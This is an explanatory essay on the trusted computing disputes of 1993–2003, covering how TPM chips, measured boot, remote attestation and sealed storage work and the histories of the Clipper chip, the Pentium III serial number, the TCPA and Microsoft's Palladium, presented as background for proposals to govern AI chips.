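# The trusted computing controversies of the 2000s and their lessons for governing AI chips

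## How a computer proves to others what software it runs

Trusted computing is a set of hardware and software techniques that let a computer prove to a remote party which software it is running, and that tie secrets to that software. It is disputed because once a computer can prove its state to others, they can require it to follow their rules.

An industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, took up the idea for personal computers in 1999, and Microsoft announced its own design for Windows in 2002. Their engineers wanted machines that could resist viruses and protect cryptographic keys from theft. Critics expected software firms and film studios to use the same functions against the people who had bought the machines. Much of the plan never shipped, but a good deal of it did, mostly through a small security chip called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and related functions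 now run in phones and cloud servers. Since 2023, researchers and lawmakers have proposed similar functions for the chips that train and run AI systems, so that a chip could report where it is or what kind of work it is doing. These proposals have revived the old argument.

The critics thought that computer owners were protected because outsiders could not tell what software they ran. In *Trusted Computing*, a 2003 report for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, Schoen argued that a website that cannot reliably tell which browser a visitor runs cannot reliably force a browser on anyone. A reader who commented on LWN's *The EFF's report on trusted computing* that October doubted that the technology could change this. A machine's owner controls every reply it sends, so a distant server needs some reason to trust what the machine reports about its software. To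 provide one, the designers relied on a record that software cannot rewrite and a signing key that the owner cannot copy.

### Measuring a boot

Software cannot reliably check its own integrity. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) points out that malware running with the same privileges as an antivirus program can switch that program off. The consortium therefore wanted a place outside the computer's main memory to record what had run, in a part that would add no more than about a dollar to the price of a PC. The result was the TPM, a passive chip that stores keys, does some cryptography and responds to commands from other software. It does not inspect the computer and cannot stop a program.

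The record consists of hashes. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 20 bytes for SHA-1, the function used in the early chips. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives an unrelated string, and nobody has a practical way to construct a file that matches a string chosen in advance. In trusted computing, a hash taken of a piece of software before it runs is called a measurement.

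*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a machine that boots in three stages. The machine first runs code that the manufacturer has fixed in read-only memory. That code loads the bootloader (a small program that finds and starts the operating system), hashes it, stores the hash safely, and only then runs it. The bootloader does the same with the kernel, the core of the operating system. A kernel could go on to measure applications in the same way. A malicious bootloader could do anything once it starts, but its hash is already recorded by then. Nothing runs before the read-only code, so nothing can measure it independently. In the TPM design, the read-only code identifies itself by sending the chip a value.

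The TPM keeps these measurements in special registers, each the size of one hash. No command writes a value into a register directly. Software can only "extend" it, and the chip then computes

new value = H(old value || measurement)

where H is the hash function and the two bars mean that the chip joins the two strings end to end before it hashes them.

A toy example shows that the register's final value depends on the order of the measurements. Suppose that H triples the old value, adds the new measurement and keeps the last two digits, and that the register starts at 0. Let the read-only code, the bootloader and the kernel have the measurements 12, 45 and 70. The register goes to 12, then to 81 (36 + 45), then to 13 (the last two digits of 243 + 70 = 313). If the kernel's measurement arrives before the bootloader's, the register goes to 12, then 6, then 63. The record needs to capture order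 because a program that starts before the kernel can tamper with it, while one that starts later may not be able to.

The toy example also shows why the chip needs a proper hash. An attacker whose machine stands at 63 and who wants it to show 13 can simply send the measurement 24, since 189 + 24 ends in 13. With a SHA-1 register, the attacker would have to find an input that hashes to one particular 160-bit value, which would take about 2^160 attempts by trial and error. Restarting the machine also returns the register to its starting value, but the read-only code then takes control again. The *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the specification from the Trusted Computing Group, the consortium that succeeded the Alliance, allows some registers to be cleared by an authorised command without a restart. Separate documents for each type of machine specify which ones, and the boot record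 is trustworthy only if the registers that hold it are not among them.

Finding two different files with the same SHA-1 hash should have taken about 2^80 attempts. An attack from 2005 cut that to 2^69, and in 2013 Osborn and Challener put the figure at around 2^61.5. An attacker with such a pair could submit a harmless program for approval and then run a harmful one with the same hash. Matching a value that somebody else's software had produced remains far harder. Version 2.0 of the TPM specification supports newer hash functions, with a separate bank of registers for each.

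### One quote from start to finish

Remote attestation is the step that takes this record out of the machine. The chip signs the register values, and the signed message, the "quote", goes to a verifier, the party that decides whether to accept it. Osborn and Challener follow a laptop that asks to join a company network. With the certificate and the log that the TPM specification provides for, the exchange runs like this:

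1. The laptop asks for access. The company's server replies with a fresh random number.
2. Software on the laptop passes the number to the TPM and names the key with which the chip should sign.
3. The TPM hashes the register values together with the random number and signs the result.
4. The laptop returns the quote, a certificate for the signing key and a log of the individual measurements.
5. The server checks the signature and the number, checks that the certificate comes from an authority it accepts, and compares the measurements with a list of accepted values. It then grants or denies access.

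The random number assures the server that the chip signed the quote after the server asked for it. Without it, a laptop could store a quote from a day when its software was in order and replay it indefinitely. But Birkholz and colleagues note that the random number doesn't show how old the measurements in the quote are, and that a machine's state may change right after it produces the quote. A laptop that booted three weeks ago and has since picked up malware can return a freshly signed quote whose measurements date from the boot.

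The log exists because a register holds only one final hash, however many programs went into it. A verifier that knows the final value for an approved configuration can compare it directly with the signed value. It often doesn't know that value for a real PC, which has firmware and drivers from many suppliers. In that case, it repeats the extend calculation for each log entry in order and checks whether the result matches the signed value. If it does, the log is accurate, and the verifier can judge each entry separately. The log needs no protection because an altered one would produce a different result.

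The doubtful LWN reader's way round all this was to let one machine run the approved browser and route everybody else's requests through it. A random number doesn't prevent this, because the machine with the approved browser signs the number on behalf of the others. Birkholz and colleagues instead require that evidence be tied securely to the environment it describes, so that a verifier cannot mistake one machine's report for another's. A company can do this fairly easily because it can keep a list of its laptops and their keys, but it is harder for a website with millions of anonymous visitors.

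### The keys and what they rest on

A signature proves something only if the verifier knows whose key made it. Each TPM can derive an endorsement key from a secret seed unique to that chip, and the chip's maker can issue a certificate stating that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. Signing every quote with the endorsement key would be the simplest scheme, but every party that received a quote would see the same identity and could pool its records with others. The designers worked on this privacy problem for years.

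The TPM signs quotes with an attestation key instead of its endorsement key. The owner's software can have the TPM create any number of attestation keys, and a certificate authority certifies each one. The authority first needs evidence that the new key is in a genuine chip, but the endorsement key usually only decrypts, so it can't sign the new key to provide that evidence. Under the specification, the authority instead encrypts a secret to the endorsement key and attaches the identifier of the new attestation key. The TPM releases the secret only if it holds the endorsement key and has the named attestation key loaded. When the authority receives the correct secret, it knows that both keys are in the same chip and issues the certificate. A verifier who later receives a quote sees only the attestation key.

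If the owner could have the attestation key sign any text, the owner could write a fake quote and have the chip sign it. The TPM therefore begins every message about its own state with a fixed marker. The attestation key signs outside data only if the TPM has hashed that data and checked that it does not begin with the marker. Software on the laptop can withhold or delay a quote, but it can't forge one. In March 2026 the Trusted Computing Group added algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers for endorsement and attestation keys (*New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks*, 2026).

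None of this helps if the TPM receives false measurements, since it relies on another component to supply them. If the first code a machine ran sent a genuine TPM the hashes of approved software while running something else, the TPM would sign those hashes and the quote would pass every check. The computer's manufacturer therefore issues another certificate, stating that the chip is properly attached to a machine with the right starting code.

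The specification calls the parts at the bottom of this chain "roots of trust". A root of trust is an element that people must trust because they cannot detect its misbehaviour. A trusted platform has three: one for measurement (the first code that runs), one for storage (the TPM's shielded memory) and one for reporting (the signing function). The specification allows the TPM to be either a separate chip or code that runs on the main processor in a special mode that ordinary software cannot enter.

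A verifier who relies on a quote therefore trusts the manufacturer's word instead of the owner's. Schoen worried that a manufacturer might secretly build the functions wrongly, and a verifier could not detect this from the quote. The owner also has physical access to the chip, which makes it easier to attack. Under the specification, a TPM is meant to resist all software attacks, but only the physical attacks its security profile covers. Birkholz and colleagues observe that a verifier may for this reason trust only devices on its own premises.

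### Sealed storage

The registers can also be used for sealed storage, which needs no distant verifier. The TPM encrypts data so that it can be decrypted only on the same machine and in the same software state. Osborn and Challener describe how the early chips tied data to one machine. The TPM creates a key, adds a secret value that exists only inside the chip, encrypts the bundle under a root key that stays in the TPM, and returns the result to the program, which can store it on an ordinary disk. Anyone can copy the encrypted bundle, but no other chip can decrypt it. Software can also specify register values, and the chip will then decrypt the bundle only if the registers match.

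BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, seals the disk key to the TPM. Each time the computer starts, the chip compares its registers with the values they held when the key was sealed. If they match, it releases the key and the user notices nothing. If a thief has planted malicious code in the boot chain, the measurements differ and the chip withholds the key. The user then has to type a recovery password to unlock the disk.

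A thief might leave the boot chain alone, start the computer from a disk with a different operating system, and request the old disk's key from the TPM there. Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures* describes the defense against this. Windows seals the key so that the TPM releases it only while register 11 is zero, and the boot manager changes register 11 whenever it hands over to a boot loader, rogue or legitimate. The thief's system therefore starts too late to get the key, and it can't set the register back to zero because the registers' arithmetic is one-way. BitLocker does not fully protect against a skilled attacker with plenty of time and a soldering iron if the machine releases its key without requiring any input from the user. For that case, Microsoft recommends using a PIN in addition to the TPM.

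The chip does not distinguish a thief's changes from an owner's, so an owner who alters the firmware settings can trigger the same lockout. With BitLocker, the owner can use the recovery password, and Windows can seal the key again to the new values after an upgrade, as Microsoft explains in its support pages. The owner has both remedies only because BitLocker sealed the key on the owner's behalf. A company that sealed its own data on a customer's computer could keep the means of recovery to itself.

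Sealing can also replace a quote. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework* (2025) uses "implicit attestation" for cases where a device can use a capability, such as a key, only when it is the right device in an approved state. A server that sees the key in use can infer the device's state without asking for the registers. Microsoft's design of the early 2000s combined sealing and attestation with curtained memory, which even the operating system could not read, and with protected paths from the keyboard and to the screen.

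### Secure boot and measured boot

People often confuse measured boot with secure boot, which Microsoft introduced to PCs with Windows 8. With secure boot, the firmware checks the signature on the bootloader and refuses to run one that lacks approval, whereas measured boot lets the machine run whatever it finds and records it. Under the Trusted Computing Group's principle for measured boot, a platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, but it has to report that state accurately.

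Osborn and Challener consider measured boot much more comprehensive than secure boot. It does cover more, since it can record every stage of booting, while secure boot as they describe it checks the bootloader's signature. But a record doesn't stop anything by itself. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) concedes that a verifier who merely files attestations where nobody reads them does nothing for security. Some party has to grant or withhold something based on the result. Secure boot works without a network connection and gives power to whoever controls the list of approved signers. Measured boot leaves the owner free to run anything, but gives power to whoever can demand a quote and deny the machine access.

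Secure Boot and TPM measurement can work together. By default, BitLocker relies on the TPM's register 7, which holds the Secure Boot measurement, so the disk key stays locked if that measurement changes. The TPM specification describes a similar choice for verifiers in general. A verifier can keep a list of hashes, which identify code exactly, but the list needs a new entry for every update. Alternatively, the machine can record who signed each piece of code, and the verifier can keep a much shorter list of signers. However, an old version with a security hole still has a valid signature after a fix is released, so the verifier also needs a way to revoke particular releases.

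### What a quote leaves out

A quote identifies software but does not assess its quality. Schoen stressed in 2003 that a hash can only distinguish one program from another and reveal whether somebody has changed a program. The word "trusted" is misleading because, in the consortium's specification, it means only that an observer can predict how a machine will behave, and the example given there is that people expect a thief to behave like a thief. A program with many security holes has as valid a measurement as a sound one, and the measurement does not change if an attacker exploits a hole after the program has loaded.

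A quote also covers only the components the machine measured. Another LWN commenter pointed out that the owner of a machine with approved music software could still rewire the audio output and record the music from it.

A hash identifies software but doesn't show whether it is any good, so somebody has to examine the software and publish the hash of what they examined. The consortium's 2026 article accepts that a software hash becomes meaningful once it is tied to something like an audit, and that a customer who fears a government has compelled a cloud provider to run a compromised build learns nothing from an unexplained hash. The verifier chooses which hashes to accept, and can do so for any reason. A bank might exclude versions with known flaws, but it might also exclude every operating system but one because testing the others costs money. Its server would then turn away somebody who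 had knowingly and competently modified their own kernel, even though their computer produced a genuine quote with an accurate measurement.

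## The Clipper chip, the Pentium III serial number and the first trusted computing specification, 1993–2002

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which published Schoen's report in 2003, had campaigned against a different security chip in the early 1990s. The government had developed that chip so that police could listen to encrypted telephone calls.

### Clipper

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a box that encrypted calls on an ordinary telephone line. According to a 2023 retrospective in Gizmodo, AT&T offered it to business executives for $1,295, and federal law enforcement feared criminals would use it to escape wiretaps. The Clinton administration saw three options, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). It could do nothing and lose much of its power to wiretap, promote weak encryption that would leave everyone's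 calls exposed, or promote strong encryption for which the government had access to the keys. It chose the last, and in April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which manufacturers would build into telephones.

Each Clipper chip left the factory with a secret, permanent "unit key". The government split a copy of this key into two parts and deposited them with two "escrow agents", one in the Department of Commerce and one in the Treasury. For each encrypted call, the two phones used a session key. The chip also had to transmit a "law enforcement access field", which contained the chip's serial number and the session key, encrypted with the unit key. The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" shared by every Clipper chip.

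An agency that had tapped the line first decrypted the field with the family key and read the serial number. It took that number and a court order to the two escrow agents, combined the parts of the unit key that they released, and used the unit key to recover the session key and then the conversation. One chip's unit key was enough to decrypt both sides of the call. The people on the line would learn of the tap when it ended, at the earliest.

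The Clipper chip's encryption was strong for its time. Its algorithm, Skipjack, used 80-bit keys, which allowed about 17 million times as many possible keys as the 56-bit standard of the day. But the National Security Agency had designed Skipjack and kept it secret, so the public could not check it. A few outside experts with security clearances examined it in 1993 and reported that, in the limited time they had, they found no faster way to break it than trying every key.

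A government advisory board on computer security held hearings on the plan and criticised it in two resolutions in June 1993. The Electronic Privacy Information Center also lists a protest letter from cryptography and security experts in January 1994 and a petition with more than 50,000 responses. The administration could reply that most telephone calls had no encryption. The National Research Council accepted that a Clipper phone would protect its owner better than an ordinary one. But it would be less secure than an equally strong phone without escrow, because anyone who got past the safeguards on the stored keys could use them to decrypt calls.

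Nobody had to use the chip, and critics asked why a criminal would buy a phone that the government had announced it could tap. The administration answered that good escrowed products would satisfy honest buyers and shrink the market for unescrowed ones, leaving criminals with fewer alternatives. That could work only if Clipper phones sold in large numbers, and they didn't. By early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 secure telephones across four models, only two of which contained the Clipper chip, so buyers who disliked escrow could choose one of the other two.

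Most of the demand came from the government. EPIC (1993) published a government briefing from February of that year that included a plan to buy 9,000 of the devices for about $9 million. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, recalls in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* that the government became the only major customer and that most of its units sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

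In 1994 Blaze found a flaw that let users keep the chip's encryption while disabling the government's access. Gizmodo attributes Clipper's failure to this flaw, but Blaze told the magazine that engineers could have fixed it and that Clipper was "killed for the wrong reasons". In his view the real faults were the secret algorithm and the store of keys that somebody might compromise. Low sales probably did more damage than the flaw, since the strategy depended on the chip becoming the normal choice.

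In a July 1994 letter to Representative Maria Cantwell, Vice President Al Gore retreated by limiting the Clipper standard to telephones and excluding computer networks. EFF (1994) called Clipper "a dead end" two days later. But in the same letter, quoted in Computer-Mediated Communication Magazine (1994), Gore set the goal of developing another key escrow system that computer users around the world would accept. In November 1995 the administration drafted rules for exporting software with 64-bit keys, under which the encryption would not work until a government-approved agent held the keys. The National Security Agency was meanwhile inviting bids for 750,000 Fortezza cards, plug-in security cards for the Defense Department's message system. The cards used the same algorithm and escrow agents as Clipper. Escrow could spread inside an organisation that ordered its staff to use it, but it failed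 among buyers who had a choice, and by 1996 the Clipper proposal was dead. In 2025 Nvidia cited Clipper as a warning against backdoors in AI chips.

### The Pentium III serial number

Intel, the largest maker of PC processors, started the next dispute without government involvement. In January 1999 it announced that every Pentium III would carry a unique serial number that software could read. Tom's Hardware's *Latest News from AMD and Intel* reports that Intel presented the number at a security conference that month as the first of several planned "building blocks" for PC security. A hardware random number generator was to follow that year, and further functions in 2000. Intel expected companies to use the number to track their machines, and online shops to use it, along with passwords, to recognise customers.

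A website could read the Pentium III's serial number only by sending the visitor's PC a program to do so. A program could also make the number unreadable, and only a reset of the processor, usually a restart, could make it readable again. Intel had left the number readable by default, so a user who wanted privacy had to switch it off after every restart.

On January 25, 1999, the campaign group Junkbusters, EPIC and Privacy International called for a boycott of the chip, CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999) reported. They feared that companies could follow people across the internet without their knowledge. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999) compared the serial number with cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. In it, an ACLU official pointed out that one site's cookies mean nothing to another site. A single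 number attached to the computer would allow sites to combine their records.

Intel gave way the same day and announced that users would have to turn the number on themselves. Jason Catlett, the president of Junkbusters, agreed that this was better but did not end the boycott. The groups later extended the boycott to any PC maker that shipped the chip, according to The Irish Times' *Intel inside may put privacy offside*. Another group, the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate.

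The new default relied on a small program that switched the number off whenever the PC started. In February the German magazine *c't* claimed that software could switch it back on. Intel responded in a briefing for PC makers, which The Register later published as *Intel Processor Serial Number Q&A for OEMs* (2000). Intel denied that *c't* had working software that could do this. It conceded that some PCs reset the processor when they woke from sleep, which made the number readable until Intel's program, which checked about every 15 seconds, switched it off again. Intel also admitted that a skilled attacker could defeat any software, including its own. By its own count, the company was getting a hundred or more queries a day about privacy, compared with the thousands a day it got in 1994 over a fault in the original Pentium.

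The security researcher Schneier (1999) argued in *Intel's Processor ID* that the serial number would not make online trade safer, prevent fraud or protect digital content. He compared it to a national identity card, which works only if the merchant can examine it and check that it is not forged. An online shop could not examine the chip and instead received a number from software on the customer's PC, which the customer could alter. The TPM's signed quote was a way around this problem.

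In April 2000 Intel decided to leave the serial number out of its next processor, Willamette. In *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip*, McCullagh (2000) quoted an anonymous source at the company who said that the gains "were not sufficient to overcome the bad rep it would give us". Intel also dropped support for hardware digital certificates, which banks would have liked. A week later the company confirmed that it was dropping the serial number and denied that privacy groups had forced the decision, although a spokesman acknowledged "an element of negativity" around the number. Intel had little to lose by then, and a more useful function might have survived the same protest. In The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000), a Microsoft spokesman said that his company had never used the number and knew of no software company that had.

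### The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance

On October 11, 1999, before Intel dropped the serial number, it joined Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Microsoft in announcing the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA). Metzger (1999), in *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance Invites Companies to Join*, forwarded their press release to a mailing list for cryptographers. The founders presented the alliance as a way to make business on the internet safer, and cited a forecast that online trade between companies would grow from $43 billion in 1998 to $1.3 trillion in 2003. They planned a common hardware standard for storing secrets, generating random numbers and signing data. They were also looking at ways to check the firmware and operating system for tampering and to supply information about a platform's integrity, an idea that later developed into remote attestation. They promised that the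 computer's owner would "maintain complete control over information contained by the system".

The promise did not reassure everybody. The Register's *Intel, MS, other names face fresh privacy row* (2000) reported that about 70 companies had joined by April 2000 and that members had to sign non-disclosure agreements to learn more about the plans. The article recalled the trouble over the Pentium III and quoted an unnamed observer, who thought the project was just what the music industry, Hollywood and the big software companies might like and predicted that people who modified their PCs in the "wrong" way might be shut out of the Web. A Linux distributor such as Red Hat could get a certificate for its own build of the kernel, but users who recompiled that kernel could not use the certificate. The article appeared nine months before the alliance published a specification and two years before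 Microsoft announced its design, and it already contained most of the later argument about attestation.

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge University, believed that the serial number affair had led to the alliance. He wrote in *Trusted Computing Frequently Asked Questions* (2002) that Intel had begun a programme in the mid-1990s to put the functions of a TPM inside its main processor or a neighbouring chip by 2000, with the serial number as a first step. He suspected that the public reaction had made Intel hold back and look for partners, including Microsoft, so that it would not face the criticism alone.

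He gave no source for this, but part of it can be confirmed. Intel described the serial number as the first of several steps, with more to come in 2000. The alliance appeared less than nine months after the boycott began. When Intel dropped the number, it said the technologies the alliance was promoting were better suited to security. McCullagh's source indicates that Intel also kept other security functions out of Willamette, partly because of its reputation.

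The evidence that the backlash caused the alliance is weaker. In its January 1999 plan, before the boycott, Intel had already called on the industry to work together on a "Trusted, Connected PC". IDC, a market research firm, wrote in a white paper that IBM had also designed its own embedded security chip without waiting for the others. The paper flatters IBM and circulated with its product documents, but IBM did bring such a chip to market before its partners. The order of events also weakens Anderson's account, because Intel abandoned the serial number about six months after helping to found the alliance. The protest probably made Intel reluctant to put security functions into its own processors under its own name, and an industry standard offered another way to get them into PCs, but the alliance might well have formed without the protest.

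The founders aimed to propose a specification in the second half of 2000, and version 1.0 came out on January 30, 2001. Jim Ward of IBM expected large companies with many branch offices to be among the first buyers, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *IBM Industry Group Unveil Secure Platform* (2001). Separate documents covered the TPM, its use in a PC and a way to measure compliance. Version 1.1b followed in February 2002. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCPA Main Specification* (2002), which contains that version, is 332 pages long.

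IBM had put security chips into its NetVista desktops by the time the first version of the specification appeared. In April 2002 it launched the ThinkPad T30 laptop, and a release on the website of its partner Cisco described the security hardware in some T30 models as the first to conform to version 1.1. eWeek reported that no earlier laptop had the system, but according to *Embedded Security Subsystem*, a page on the ThinkPad users' site ThinkWiki, IBM had already fitted an earlier version in the T23. The T30 was therefore probably the first laptop to meet the new standard, though not the first with a security chip. Its buyers got software that automatically encrypted files, folders and email. Tech Monitor reported in April 2003 that IBM was still the only company to have brought to market products that supported the specifications.

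### The law behind the lock

When the alliance wrote its specification, US copyright law already protected technical locks. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, or to sell tools for doing so. The law protects copyrighted works and not chips as such, so Anderson overstated the point when he wrote in 2002 that it already made cracking the security chip illegal in the United States. Owners who broke into a TPM to recover their own letters would not be circumventing anyone else's copyright protection. But if a film studio used the chip to guard the key to a film, owners who extracted that key could break the law even if they had paid for the film and only wanted to watch it on another player.

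Senator Ernest "Fritz" Hollings of South Carolina, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted to make such locks compulsory. His Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act, introduced in March 2002, would have banned the sale of digital media devices without approved copy protection. Manufacturers and copyright owners would have had a chance to agree on a standard first, and the Federal Communications Commission would have written one if they failed. Anderson named the security chip the "Fritz chip" after the senator and claimed that Hollings was trying to make trusted computing mandatory in all consumer electronics. The bill did not name the TCPA's chip or any other technology, but a general duty to protect content would have given manufacturers a reason to adopt the chip.

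Congress never voted on the bill. According to *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003), Hollings had lost his committee chairmanship by August 2003 and was due to retire. PC makers could leave copy protection out of their machines, but the 1998 law still applied to owners who broke any protection a manufacturer had included.

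## Microsoft's Palladium and its link to copy protection, 2002–2003

In June 2002, three months after Senator Hollings introduced his bill, Microsoft announced a design for Windows that could enforce copy protection without any such law. Levy (2002) broke the news in the Newsweek article *The Big Secret*, after Microsoft gave him a first look at the project, code-named Palladium. New functions in Windows would work with redesigned PC hardware to protect a program's secrets from all other software on the same machine.

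Levy traced the project to 1997, when Peter Biddle, Microsoft's contact with the DVD industry, was looking for a way to address Hollywood's fear of digital copying. Biddle and two researchers, Paul England and John Manferdelli, took time from their regular jobs to work on the idea and decided that part of the system had to be in hardware. Intel turned them down at first but later agreed. AMD, its main rival, was already considering similar ideas. Microsoft made Palladium a formal project in October 2001, and Levy expected it in the next big Windows release, around 2004. In *Interview with Palladium's Mario Juarez* (Becker, 2002), Juarez, the product manager, would say only "mid-decade" when pressed for a date.

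Levy's article also listed an end to viruses and spam among the benefits. A year later, in a technical FAQ, Microsoft (2003) attributed this claim to media hype and said that the technology would not end either by itself. But in an interview that Microsoft (2002) published on July 1, Manferdelli had said that Palladium would greatly reduce the risk of many viruses. Microsoft's engineers described a more modest design, which would give a program a place to keep secrets while a virus ran elsewhere on the machine.

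### Two halves of one machine

Windows contained tens of millions of lines of code, and much of the code that ran with full privileges was device drivers from many suppliers. One faulty driver could expose everything on the computer. Game consoles avoid this problem by running only approved software. *A Trusted Open Platform*, a 2003 article by England, Lampson and three other Microsoft architects, explains why they wanted another solution for the PC, which had to keep running any program its owner chose. They left Windows as it was and put a much smaller protected system beside it.

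In *An Overview of Palladium*, a talk at MIT in October 2002, LaMacchia explained how the processor would separate ordinary Windows, which Microsoft called the left-hand side, from the protected system, which it called the right-hand side. The processor would have a new "trusted" mode, and software running in the ordinary mode could not access any page of memory marked as trusted. A small security kernel, the nexus, would run the right-hand side and host protected programs called nexus computing agents. An agent could be a complete program or handle the sensitive part of an ordinary one, such as signing a payment.

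According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Palladium Dont Fear the Nexus* (2003), the nexus would start only on request, and the user had to choose to run a program in protected form. Microsoft's FAQ used this to answer the charge that the PC would run only approved software. Since the nexus took no part in booting, it could not block Linux, an old Windows program or an MP3 player.

The late start also changed what the security chip measured. The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance's design took a series of hashes as the machine booted. Palladium needed only a hash of the nexus, according to *Palladium summary?* (2002), Seth Schoen's notes on a meeting with the Palladium team. The notes record his impressions, and he asked readers not to attribute them to Microsoft. The processor and chipset put the machine into a known state before they loaded the nexus, so a verifier did not have to trust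 the firmware, the drivers or Windows.

Anderson and Microsoft disagreed about what the nexus would check. Anderson wrote in 2003 that it would compare the hardware with an approved list, refuse revoked software and send the PC online for a new certificate after major changes. Microsoft said in its FAQ that the design needed neither a central authority nor an online connection, and that anyone could write an agent without Microsoft's approval. The engineers' papers support Microsoft on this point. They describe a nexus that identifies whatever agent is running, while other parties decide whether that agent is acceptable.

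### The four functions and the hardware they needed

Microsoft grouped the new functions into four categories. The first was curtained memory, which would isolate trusted pages of memory. It had to block devices as well as programs, because a disk controller or network card can read a PC's memory without going through the processor. According to Schoen's notes, a modified chipset would block that access.

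Secure input and output protected the route between an agent and the person using it. The keyboard or a special USB hub would encrypt keystrokes, and a new graphics processor would receive the agent's output in encrypted form. At a trade show in November 2002, covered by Microsoft (2002), Biddle pointed out that anyone could look into a graphics card's memory, even while it held a customer's banking transactions. LaMacchia's concern was that malware unable to break into an agent might still draw a convincing copy of its window and ask for the password there.

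Sealed storage worked much as it does in a TPM, except that the program sealing the data named the software that could read it:

Seal(secret, N) → blob

Unseal(blob) → secret, if the software now running has the hash N; otherwise an error

N was the hash of a nexus, and the nexus offered the same service to its agents. An owner could restart the PC with a nexus that allowed debugging and examine any program, but the chip would then not unseal the program's data. The chip also added a random number each time it sealed something, because otherwise a website could have had every visitor's PC seal the same text and used the result as the PC's serial number.

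To keep sealed data readable after a kernel update, England and colleagues suggested that the maker sign a statement containing the new version's hash. The old kernel would check the signature and reseal its secrets to the new version.

For attestation, the chip produced a quote by signing the hash of the nexus, as a TPM does with its registers. In a May 2003 Q&A (Microsoft, 2003), Bryan Willman, one of the architects, compared this to a notary, who confirms who signed a document without judging its contents.

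The chip would release the public half of its unique key only once after each power-up, to stop websites from using the key as a serial number. Microsoft also wanted outside firms to certify temporary keys, much as certificate authorities do for a TPM's attestation keys.

All this required a security chip on the motherboard and changes to the processor, its memory management, the chipset, the graphics processor and the input devices. Intel called its part LaGrande Technology, and AMD called its own Secure Execution Mode. Microsoft expected the next TPM, version 1.2, to serve as the security chip, and said that the version 1.1 chips IBM was already selling were inadequate. Even the new TPM could not isolate memory or protect the screen. Will Poole, a Microsoft vice president, told Levy that the company would have to ship 100 million units before Palladium made a real difference, and it could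 not do that without the chip and PC makers.

### A film server and an approved player

Suppose that a studio rents films online and wants to send them only to a player that will not save copies. The player has an ordinary Windows part, with the menus and the download manager, and an agent that handles the key and the decrypted picture. With Palladium, a rental could run like this:

1. The customer starts the player. The processor enters trusted mode and loads the nexus, and the security chip records the hash of the nexus.
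2. The nexus loads the agent into curtained memory and works out the agent's identity from its code.
3. The studio's server sends a random number. The agent creates a temporary pair of keys and asks for a quote that covers the random number and the public key.
4. The nexus signs a statement that binds both to the agent's identity. The chip's quote, or a certificate based on one, shows that the signature comes from that nexus on a genuine machine.
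5. The server checks the signatures and certificates, and checks that both the nexus and the agent are on its list. It then encrypts the film key with the agent's public key and sends it along with the encrypted film.
6. The agent recovers the film key inside curtained memory, decrypts the film and sends the picture to the graphics processor over the protected path.
7. If the rental lasts a week, the agent seals the film key to itself, so that the customer can watch again without asking the server.

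Each function blocks a different way of making a copy:

| What the owner tries | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| Copying the encrypted film and the sealed key to another PC | Sealed storage: only the original chip can unseal the key |
| Searching memory for the film key while the film plays | Curtained memory |
| Recording the picture with a screen-capture program | Secure output |
| Writing a player that saves the film, and asking the server for a key | Attestation |

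Without attestation, Palladium's other three features would not protect a studio's films. A computer's owner could write a player that claims to be the approved one. The studio's server could not distinguish the two, so it would send the key, which would arrive in ordinary memory, where the owner could copy it. Curtained memory and secure output protect only programs that use them, and this player would not. Sealed storage can guard a key only after the right program has received it. The studio might try encrypting each film to a key that the approved player had sealed earlier, but it would first need proof that the approved player held that key, and that proof is a form of attestation.

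Attestation is also the only one of the four functions meant mainly to provide information to someone else's computer. An owner can use the other three against viruses without reporting anything to anyone.

Studios would still have lost some films under Palladium. Microsoft's FAQ said that the design did not defend against hardware attacks by someone in control of the machine, and Schoen's notes mention one such attack, replacing the memory with special chips that an outside circuit can read. A broken chip's keys worked for only one machine, so its owner could not publish a program that repeated the attack elsewhere, but could still publish the film. If owners broke one machine in a million, 100 million PCs would include 100 broken ones, and the owner of any of them could release a clean copy to the whole internet. A company that sent a secret plan to 500 of its own PCs would face only about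 one chance in 2,000 that any of them was broken. England and colleagues accepted that a film distributor had to assume some customers would get round the protection. They thought the design suited company networks better because the company also controls the machines.

### What Microsoft said it was for

Bill Gates told Levy, "We came at this thinking about music", but said the team then found e-mail and documents "far more interesting domains". A sender might stop recipients from forwarding a message, or an author might make a document readable for only a week. Manferdelli said instead that a few employees working on content protection for online movies had realised about four years earlier that their ideas had much wider uses.

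According to Schoen's notes, the reason for this shift was that the team had decided protecting privacy and protecting copyright were the same technical problem, because in both cases one party's data sits on another party's computer. Willman's example in 2003 was a customer who sends a mailing address to an online shop. With attestation, the customer could check that the shop's software would print a label and then delete the address.

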